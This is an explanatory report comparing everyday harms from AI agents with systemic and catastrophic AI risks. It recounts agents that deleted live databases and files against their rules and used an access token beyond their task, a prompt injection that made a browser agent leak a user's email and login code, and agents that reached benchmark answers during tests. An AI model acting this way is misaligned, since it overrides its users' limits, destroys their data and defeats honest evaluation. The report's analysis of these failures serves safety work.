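# Everyday harms from AI agents compared with catastrophic and systemic AI risks

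## What is being compared, and how did the comparison arise?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal, with little or no human input at each step. Businesses use AI agents to write software, answer customers, sort email and handle payments. Some have deleted data, leaked information or gone beyond their instructions. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much such harms matter compared with the larger dangers that people associate with AI: the failure of a financial system, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and the loss of human control over AI.

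In one example of an everyday harm, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, in April 2026. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers at their counters. Crane wrote this while the data still seemed lost, but the hosting company, Railway, had recovered it by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

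The other event is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely rebounded in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, was down about 9% at its lowest point. Automated trading programs took part, though nothing like a modern AI agent existed. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, concluded that "there was no one culprit". One firm had used an algorithm to sell contracts worth over $4 billion, but investors were already nervous about Europe and buyers were scarce. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets then spread the shock to other exchanges within minutes. One restriction on one agent's access would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, whereas the 2010 sale was only a trigger, and much of the damage came from links between markets that no single firm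 controlled.

### Terms

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives the example of a holiday planner that books flights and restaurants and, if the best flight is full, tries another airline.

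An embedded agent is an AI agent built into ordinary work such as coding, payments, email or customer service, with access to live systems, the ones a business is currently running on. The term covers the PocketOS coding agent but not the same AI model answering questions in a browser window.

An everyday harm is damage from an embedded agent that falls on one user, firm or group of customers, and that society as a whole absorbs. PocketOS's lost weekend is an example. "Everyday" describes how far the damage spreads, so an everyday harm may still ruin the firm it affects.

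A systemic failure is the breakdown of a service that many organisations depend on, such as payments or air traffic, rather than of one organisation. The flash crash was a brief example.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills very many people or does lasting damage to a society, such as a war that starts because autonomous weapons misidentify a target.

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses a very similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. The usual example is a system far more capable than people that pursues a goal nobody can correct anymore. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized, a system whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible eliminates humans because they might switch it off. Most catastrophes are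 not existential, since societies have recovered from terrible wars and epidemics.

Kasirzadeh lists four common uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expected cost, which is the probability multiplied by the consequence. If an AI system gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 per consultation. Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which risk is "greater" because one means the worst possible event and the other means the expected cost.

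### Four scales

Public debate tends to sort AI dangers into "present harms" and "future risks". Those labels conflate how soon a harm comes, how large it is, how likely it is, and whether anyone can undo it. Kasirzadeh observes that researchers usually distinguish existential risks from social ones by scope and by whether society could recover. Neither criterion depends on when a harm would occur or how likely it is. Yet people have come to associate "existential" with remote risks and "everyday" with harms already happening.

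How soon a harm might occur is often a poor guide to how severe it would be. If a weapon now in service set off a war next month, the harm would be both near and catastrophic. If a household agent ordered the wrong groceries in 2045, the harm would be distant and trivial. Size is also a poor guide to permanence. In the 2010 flash crash, share prices regained most of their losses within the hour, while PocketOS waited about three days to get its records back. A leaked medical record may affect only one patient, but it can't be made private again.

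Whether a harm can be undone depends partly on how engineers build the system around the agent. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side of the PocketOS deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, so the same mistake by the same agent would now be easy to reverse.

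Likelihood is the hardest of the four to compare, because researchers can count recorded cases of frequent harms but have to rely on models, analogies and expert judgement for an event that has never happened.

### Levels of autonomy

AI agents vary widely in how much they can do before a person steps in. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, adapted from an earlier scheme. At each higher level, the user and the developer give the AI model more control over what the program does next.

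| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | At a refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | The whole program | The model summarises a complaint for a clerk |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works | The model sends the complaint to refunds or to repairs |
| Tool call | How a function runs | What functions the program performs | The model fills in the amount and triggers the refund |
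| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist | The model looks up the order, pays the refund, emails the customer and stops |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing within the program | The model writes its own script and runs it on the customer database |

Mitchell and colleagues apply the word "agent" to the whole scale. If the word means a system that acts with little human input at each step, only multi-step and fully autonomous agents clearly qualify.

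The researchers argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because a system free to write and run any code could override the people in charge of it. To reach this conclusion, they collected product descriptions, case studies, news reports and research on agents, and worked out how greater autonomy affects each of a list of values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, including how much help a user gets. Their method can show why more autonomy should bring more danger, but it does not measure how much more, since the researchers did not count accidents at each level of autonomy.

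The scale also leaves out how much an agent can access. At PocketOS the agent composed and ran its own command, which on a literal reading puts an ordinary coding assistant at the top level. But the command was destructive because the agent had found a digital key that, by Abdelwahab's account, gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the amount of damage an agent can do with its access. A simple tool call that can move a company's money may have a larger blast radius than a fully autonomous agent in a sealed test environment.

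### How widely businesses use agents

Most published figures count the use of any kind of AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December, using Census Bureau survey data, that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Overall use has grown quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

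Most of this use involves no access to live systems, so an error in a draft letter, for example, does harm only if somebody sends it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Census researchers (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), reports what workers do with generative AI, based on answers from about 117,000 businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. Writing or editing was the most common use, at 85%, followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

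Delegation is growing nonetheless. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a fifth of 1,106 US workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had once given to a colleague or contractor, but AI usually assisted with only part of a task. In Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), 16% of workers said they used the agentic tools available to them. That figure deserves little weight because Section is a vendor in this market and fewer than a tenth of its respondents could say even roughly what an AI agent is.

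Records of what agents do are more informative than surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents take through Anthropic's models. Nearly half belonged to software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, in a sample that covers a small part of one company's traffic.

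Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they were still watching its work.

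The data cover one provider and end in early 2026, and Anthropic could not always tell a real transaction from a simulated one. None of these sources gives the number of firms whose agents can change live systems. The evidence suggests that a minority of businesses have such agents, and that they are much more common at software companies than elsewhere. Other businesses rely on those companies' products, so an agent can harm firms that did not deploy it, as happened to the car-rental firms whose bookings were deleted in April.

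### How the dispute arose

The current argument dates from 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Some 33,000 people eventually signed it. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

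Critics protested that present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance, false information and lost jobs, were going unaddressed while famous people discussed hypothetical ones. They also made the distraction argument, that concern about extreme future risks draws attention away from present harms. The split soon became personal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on AI ethics, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh cites the interview as a sign of how far apart the camps had moved. She proposes that the two camps may be describing one process, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it collapses.

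By 2025 governments had begun to shift their focus away from extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) welcomed the change, arguing that policymakers and researchers with limited resources should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. It relied on the claim that AI firms were "not very close" to systems that could threaten humanity, and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That part of the argument is now outdated, but the point about limited resources does not depend on it.

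Agents changed the comparison between present harms and extreme risks. In 2023 the present harms came mostly from what AI systems wrote, recommended or classified, while the extreme risks were expected from machines that did not yet exist. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its model move a cursor and click buttons on a user's computer. When Scientific American asked researchers about agents a few months later, they raised both kinds of risk. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance, said that markets had no rules ready for agents that make financial decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, saw a clear path from agents that plan well to the loss of human control.

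The same product now raised both concerns. When an agent deletes a database that nobody asked it to touch, one observer may see a poorly restricted access key that an engineer can fix in an afternoon, while another sees an early and harmless-looking case of an AI system pursuing a goal by means its users never approved. The PocketOS incident fits both descriptions, and much of the disagreement over priorities depends on which one a person finds more telling.

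### What "comparable attention" could mean

Attention can mean research money, law, regulators' time or public concern, and a danger may deserve a large share of one and a small share of another. Railway closed the gap in its deletion process within days, without new research or a regulator. After the flash crash, Chilton called for circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. These needed regulators' time because a trading firm cannot impose them on a whole market.

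The case for research funding depends instead on whether engineers already have a safeguard. They know how to delay a deletion or limit what a key can open, so the useful step for many everyday harms may be a legal duty to do so, along with rules on who pays when an agent causes a loss. Nobody has yet invented a way to make the goals of systems more capable than people match human intentions, so a law cannot require it. Even Brookings, which ranks the danger from such systems low among current priorities, calls this a major unsolved problem.

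Public concern is the least orderly of the four. Leib (2026) reported for ABC, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane's post about the deletion went viral within days. The story was vivid and had a named victim, but its wide readership is little evidence of how common such deletions are or how much worse they could get.

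## What have AI agents in ordinary work broken, and how often do they fail?

Deleted data is the most common damage in public reports about embedded agents. The best-documented cases show in some detail what an agent had access to and what it did, but they are much less useful for estimating how often agents fail. Researchers have tried to measure failure rates with controlled tests.

### The PocketOS database

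The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, 2026, it tried to fix mismatched login credentials in the test environment by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. According to Crane, it looked for a token, a string of characters that programs use like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

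Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send a single command, and Railway's servers carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

Crane and Railway, the two parties with direct knowledge, both say the agent used a Railway token. Railway's notice to customers, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), adds that the token was long-lived and gave access to a whole account. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote instead that the agent used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

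Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been requesting limited ones for years. Abdelwahab countered that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that Railway's setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. The disagreement affects who deserves the blame, but on either account the agent obtained a token that gave it far more access than its task required.

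Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules barred the agent from running destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane published the answer as a confession. It is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model writes such explanations the same way it writes any other text, and they may not match what led to the command. The episode does show that written rules were not enough to stop the agent.

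Railway stored customers' backups in the same volume as the data, so the command deleted both. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the database, but the payment system kept billing them. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS eventually got all its data back. The lasting harm was therefore several days of disruption and emergency work. Crane's post doesn't include a dollar figure for it.

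### The television edit

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edits of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. According to Gil's (2026) retelling, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server, where the edits were stored. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

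TV4 disputes that an agent was to blame. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said the cause was unclear and stressed that the larger problem was a failed backup. After an investigation, TV4 attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff and "not AI". Priestley (2026) reported the denial on October 19 in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The edit was lost, but the raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

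The claim that an agent deleted the TV show's edit comes from anonymous sources, and the only named official who has given an account rejects it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also noted that no report explained what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server. On this evidence, the lost edit is not a confirmed agent incident, although headlines around the world presented it as one.

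### Files on personal computers

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's newly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files or live data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three cases. In one, the developer said the damage began after the agent had finished the requested task. Gil quotes the technology investor Matt Shumer, who reported losing almost every file on a Mac.

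In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on July 16, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" and described the most common pattern. The users had given the agent full access to their computers, without a sandbox (which limits the files a program can touch) or automatic review of its actions. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that tells programs where to find a user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. According to Ticong, OpenAI had documented related behaviour in its own tests before releasing the model.

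Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reported a similar accident on November 4, 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. Cross also described a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. It misjudged where the test copy ended because of a Windows feature that links one folder to another.

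The agents caused these losses through ordinary mistakes that human programmers also make. How much the user lost depended mainly on whether there was another copy that the agent could not delete.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent acts on them. Agents are vulnerable to this because a language model receives the user's request and the text it is reading as one stream of words, and has no fully reliable way to separate the user's instructions from the attacker's.

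Brave, which makes a web browser, demonstrated such an attack in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025). The target was Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that could act on sites where the user was logged in. The researchers put instructions in a comment on a public discussion page. When a user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent also followed those instructions. It looked up the user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the user's inbox, and posted both where an attacker could read them.

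The researchers demonstrated this on their own accounts, so no customer lost anything. Unlike the accidental deletions, however, this kind of failure can be caused on purpose, so an agent's average failure rate in normal use is a poor guide to how it behaves under attack. An agent that misreads a folder name once in 10,000 tasks may seem acceptable, but an attacker who finds wording that works can use it against every user of the same product.

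### What incident counts can show

The largest published collection of accidental damage comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They identified 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, or about one in 40 of all the records, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

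Halamish and Tokarev divided their cases into three categories:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Real damage to systems, money or data | 137 |
| Poor access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |

Of the 137 cases of real damage, 65 involved deletion or destroyed code, 30 disrupted services, 23 errors that nobody noticed at first, such as invented records, and 19 lost money. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Cyera does not explain the difference. Some of its examples also stretch the idea of an embedded agent, such as robotaxis that froze in traffic and a leak of customer records from the retailer Sears that Halamish and Tokarev themselves blame on badly configured storage or access controls. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage, so it has an interest in defining the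 category broadly.

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of news reports about harm from all kinds of AI. It has no product to sell, but it is not an independent check on Cyera's figures because Halamish and Tokarev drew on it for their records. The database and Cyera also count incidents differently. The database groups several users' complaints about GPT-5.6 into one incident because they concern the same model and behaviour, while Cyera counts three bills of $47,000 each, from agents stuck in loops, as three incidents. Neither total measures how many people or firms lost something.

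Entries in incident databases can also be wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page correctly dates the PocketOS deletion to April 24 and mentions the broadly scoped token. Railway announced in April that the data had been recovered, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an intergovernmental monitor, records "significant data loss". Halamish and Tokarev, writing a month after the deletion, also report that some of the data was permanently lost. Collections built from news reports will tend to overstate the damage when a case makes news on its first day and the correction gets less notice.

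A larger problem is that nobody has published the number of tasks in which an agent could have deleted data, which is needed to calculate how often agents do so. Suppose that all 65 deletions in Cyera's collection were genuine and that no others occurred. The rate would be one deletion in about 150,000 tasks if agents had carried out 10 million such tasks, but one in about 150 million if they had carried out 10 billion.

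Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code. More agents doing more work would cause more accidents even if each agent were becoming safer, and growing press interest would increase the number reported.

Surveys usually report the share of organisations that have had a problem with an agent, rather than the share of tasks that went wrong. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The survey found that 53% of organisations had seen an AI agent exceed its intended permissions, and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. A bank with one minor incident in a million tasks counts the same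 in these figures as a start-up with 50 serious ones.

Despite the inflated headlines, incidents are under-reported, and Halamish and Tokarev think they can see only a fraction of the real number. A company may see no reason to announce a leak it contained quickly, and it may never learn that an agent changed a permission setting. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a false entry in a customer's record may go unnoticed for years. Deletions outnumber silent errors by almost three to one in Cyera's collection, but the true ratio could well be the reverse.

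Loss figures are rarer still. The cost is known in the loop cases, where an agent repeatedly calls a paid service with nothing to stop it, because it appeared on a bill. One such agent made 2.3 million calls over a weekend. In another case, a user complained that Claude Code, when told to close one cryptocurrency position, had moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital token worth about a dollar) between the user's own accounts. The transfer was unauthorised, but the user still had the money. In a smaller case, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on groceries in 2025 after a newspaper columnist had asked it only to find cheap eggs. Most deletion reports include no estimate of the loss, so the total of the known sums would come mostly from the few cases in which a supplier sent an invoice.

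Incident collections can show that a type of accident happens, how it happens and which safeguard was missing. They also give a rough minimum for the number of accidents. They cannot show whether agents are more or less dangerous than the employees or older software they replace.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Controlled tests can measure how often agents fail, because the researchers know how many tasks they set. The most thorough attempt so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. The researchers begin by noting that developers usually judge agents by accuracy, the share of tasks completed correctly. Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. If one always fails on the same identifiable tenth of tasks, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails on a random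 tenth, someone has to check all of its work.

The researchers looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery, and found the same four concerns in each field. A system should behave the same way every time (consistency), cope with disturbances (robustness), signal when it is likely to fail (predictability), and do limited harm when it fails (safety). They turned these concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

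The February 2026 version of the paper covered 14 models on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA consists of open-ended questions, many of which require an agent to browse the web or read files. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service worker who must use a company's systems and follow its rules. The team has since added newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The tracker listed 15 agents on November 25, 2026.

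| Group | Measure | What the researchers compare | Range of scores, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure when the agent repeats a task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How often each type of action occurs in different runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in different runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and computing use in different runs | 0.68–0.81 |
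| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures, such as timeouts | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy before and after harmless changes, such as reordered data fields | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy before and after rephrasing the instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on tasks the agent gets right and on those it gets wrong | 0.54–0.75 |
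| Predictability | Brier score | Stated confidence and the result of each task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent stays within its rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | How severe the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Suppose, for example, that an agent handles a shop's orders. On one run it checks the stock and then charges the customer's card, and on the next it charges the card first. Both purchases go through, so outcome consistency is perfect, but the sequence of actions has changed. If the connection drops halfway, the customer in the second case may have paid for something that is out of stock.

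An agent can also be well calibrated but score poorly on discrimination, which measures how much its confidence helps the user choose which answers to check. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the user no such help. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

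An agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task gets an outcome-consistency score of (2p − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four attempts out of five. The February version used a different formula, which gave a negative number whenever the results were mixed. The software rounded that number up to zero, so an agent with four successes out of five scored the same as one that succeeded half the time. Several readers spotted the error and the researchers corrected it, so the earlier outcome-consistency scores are out of date.

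The team also found that agents could sometimes access the answers to GAIA questions. In some runs, an agent went straight to a website that hosted them. The team has blocked the routes it found and revised its results.

### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues reported in February that accuracy had risen steadily over 18 months of model releases, while overall reliability had improved only modestly. They found the same pattern when they extended the period to 24 months. The newer models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but their reliability improved only slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than the model it replaced.

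In the November figures, the most accurate agent completed 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.77 for consistency. An agent that completed only 27.6% was almost as consistent, at 0.76. The most accurate agent also tied for last place at discrimination, at 0.54, so its confidence barely helped to identify which of its answers were wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a more capable model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more from run to run.

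Other measures improved. Recent models broke the rules of the task much less often than older ones, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Nearly all agents coped well with tool failures, but many had more trouble when a user phrased the same request differently. The most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

The headline comparison somewhat overstates how far reliability lags behind accuracy. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most agents were already close to the maximum on robustness, so a third of the score had little room to rise. Accuracy had more room, and ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, while overall reliability ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. The evidence on consistency alone is more convincing, because no agent scored above 0.84 and all had plenty of room to improve.

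The researchers report safety separately from the overall score, which matters because an agent can score high on safety and still occasionally fail severely. One agent in the November table scored 0.97 for safety as a whole, 0.94 for compliance and only 0.47 for harm, meaning it rarely broke the rules but its violations tended to be serious.

Tests of this size also reveal little about very rare events. If an agent completes n tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that an agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. Aviation, one of the industries from which the Princeton team borrowed its measures, aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No published test of AI agents is nearly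 large enough to show a similar rate. Deletions like the one at PocketOS may be too rare to show up in a benchmark, and incident reports record them without showing how often they happen.

Rabanser and colleagues also did not test attacks such as prompt injection. They varied the wording of requests and introduced accidental faults, so their robustness scores do not measure how well agents resist attackers.

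### Longer tasks and real work

Many benchmark tasks are shorter than the jobs businesses now give to agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) studied agents on long tasks and found that the highest breakdown rate was 19%. In a breakdown, the agent's behaviour becomes incoherent partway through the job, which is more serious than reaching a wrong answer at the end.

The Princeton figures do not cover the strongest models at the end of 2026. Epoch AI tested some of those in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, 2026. It gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect of an employee. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below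 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgement. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a concern for any company that plans to have one agent check another.

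Epoch is one organisation with unusual work, and writing a research report to its standard is harder than issuing a refund. A report that falls short also does no damage by itself if an editor reads it first. The results do not measure how often the models tested would delete a file, but they show that high benchmark scores still do not guarantee dependable work, even from models much newer than those in the Princeton study.

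### How small error rates add up

Even a very low error rate can make a long task unreliable. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 70 steps without an error (0.99⁷⁰).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 70 steps | 200 steps |
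|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 49% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 82% |

To have a 90% chance of completing 70 steps without an error, the agent would need to get about 99.85% of its steps right. The table also shows why a modest improvement can seem dramatic. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of completing 200 steps without an error from 13% to 82%. This may be part of why agents that struggled with an hour's work can suddenly manage a day's.

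The same calculation applies to repeated runs of a whole task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. Researchers call the chance that all k attempts succeed "pass^k", and the chance that at least one succeeds "pass@k". This agent's pass@8 is 99.999999%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can try several times and keep the best result, but pass^k is more relevant to a firm whose agent issues refunds all day, since every failed run affects a customer.

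These calculations assume that runs and steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for both. Agents with the same overall success rate of 90% can perform very differently over repeated runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its chance of eight successes in a row is 43%. If another agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 90%. Real agents fall between these two cases. Princeton University researchers found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model they tested, so a good part of the failure is random, but some tasks are also harder than others.

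Errors within a single task can offset or compound one another. An agent that writes faulty code may run it, see an error message and correct the fault, losing only a little time. The high scores for coping with tool failures suggest that agents do this fairly often. For tasks with good feedback, pⁿ will therefore underestimate the chance of success.

It will be too optimistic when one mistake leads to another. An agent that misreads a folder name at step 5 may carry out the next 60 steps correctly but in the wrong folder. Abdelwahab argues that agents also lack the instinct to stop and ask for help after a mistake, and sometimes cause further damage while trying to repair the first one. That claim comes from a company explaining an embarrassing incident and isn't backed by measurements, but the PocketOS deletion fits it. The agent caused the damage by trying to fix mismatched credentials,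 a minor problem in a test environment that it could have reported before stopping.

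## How can one agent's error become a system-wide failure?

The PocketOS deletion harmed only one software company and the car-rental firms that used its product. An agent's error can become a systemic failure if it hits many organisations at once, passes from one to the next, or grows as automated systems react to each other. Very fast or irreversible errors are especially dangerous because people lose the chance to step in. Older technology has failed in each of these ways.

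Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the fullest mathematical account of how one AI agent's error could become a system-wide failure. Both work for the US Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and presents only their own views. They start with a single agent, then ask what changes when many agents, which they call a fleet, run on the same AI model.

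### Expected harm from one agent

A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would fail to recover, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to an agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

An agent is more likely to take at least one harmful action the more steps it takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has an independent 0.4% chance of being harmful, that chance is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24.

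Severity is the size of the damage, reduced by the share that people can recover. That share is the chance that somebody notices the damage in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Blast radius includes what the agent could reach through permissions it doesn't normally use, as with the token at PocketOS.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of corrupting customer records, each corrupted record costs $50 after repairs, and the agent can reach 10,000 records. The expected harm is 0.05 × $50 × 10,000, or $25,000. Halving any one of these three numbers halves the expected harm.

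An attack can simultaneously make an agent's harmful actions more likely, hide them from the people who would repair the damage, and give the agent access to more systems. Because these three factors can rise together, multiplying their separate averages doesn't give the correct average loss. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions, with about 3% of them under attack. The average loss was $1,775 per session, but multiplying the separate averages gave only $838. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The dollar amounts are invented, but the simulation shows how a firm that estimates each factor separately could greatly underestimate its risk.

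### Many firms with the same model

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Most of the affected organisations had no connection except their choice of security software. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail at once because they share a component.

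With AI agents, the shared component could be the model, if many organisations rely on the same one or a few similar ones (a model monoculture). A developer might release an update that makes the model worse at following limits, or an attacker might find a prompt injection that works on every agent built on the model. For either to cause a systemic failure, the fault must appear under conditions common across firms, reach them at about the same time, and leave them without a quick replacement for the model.

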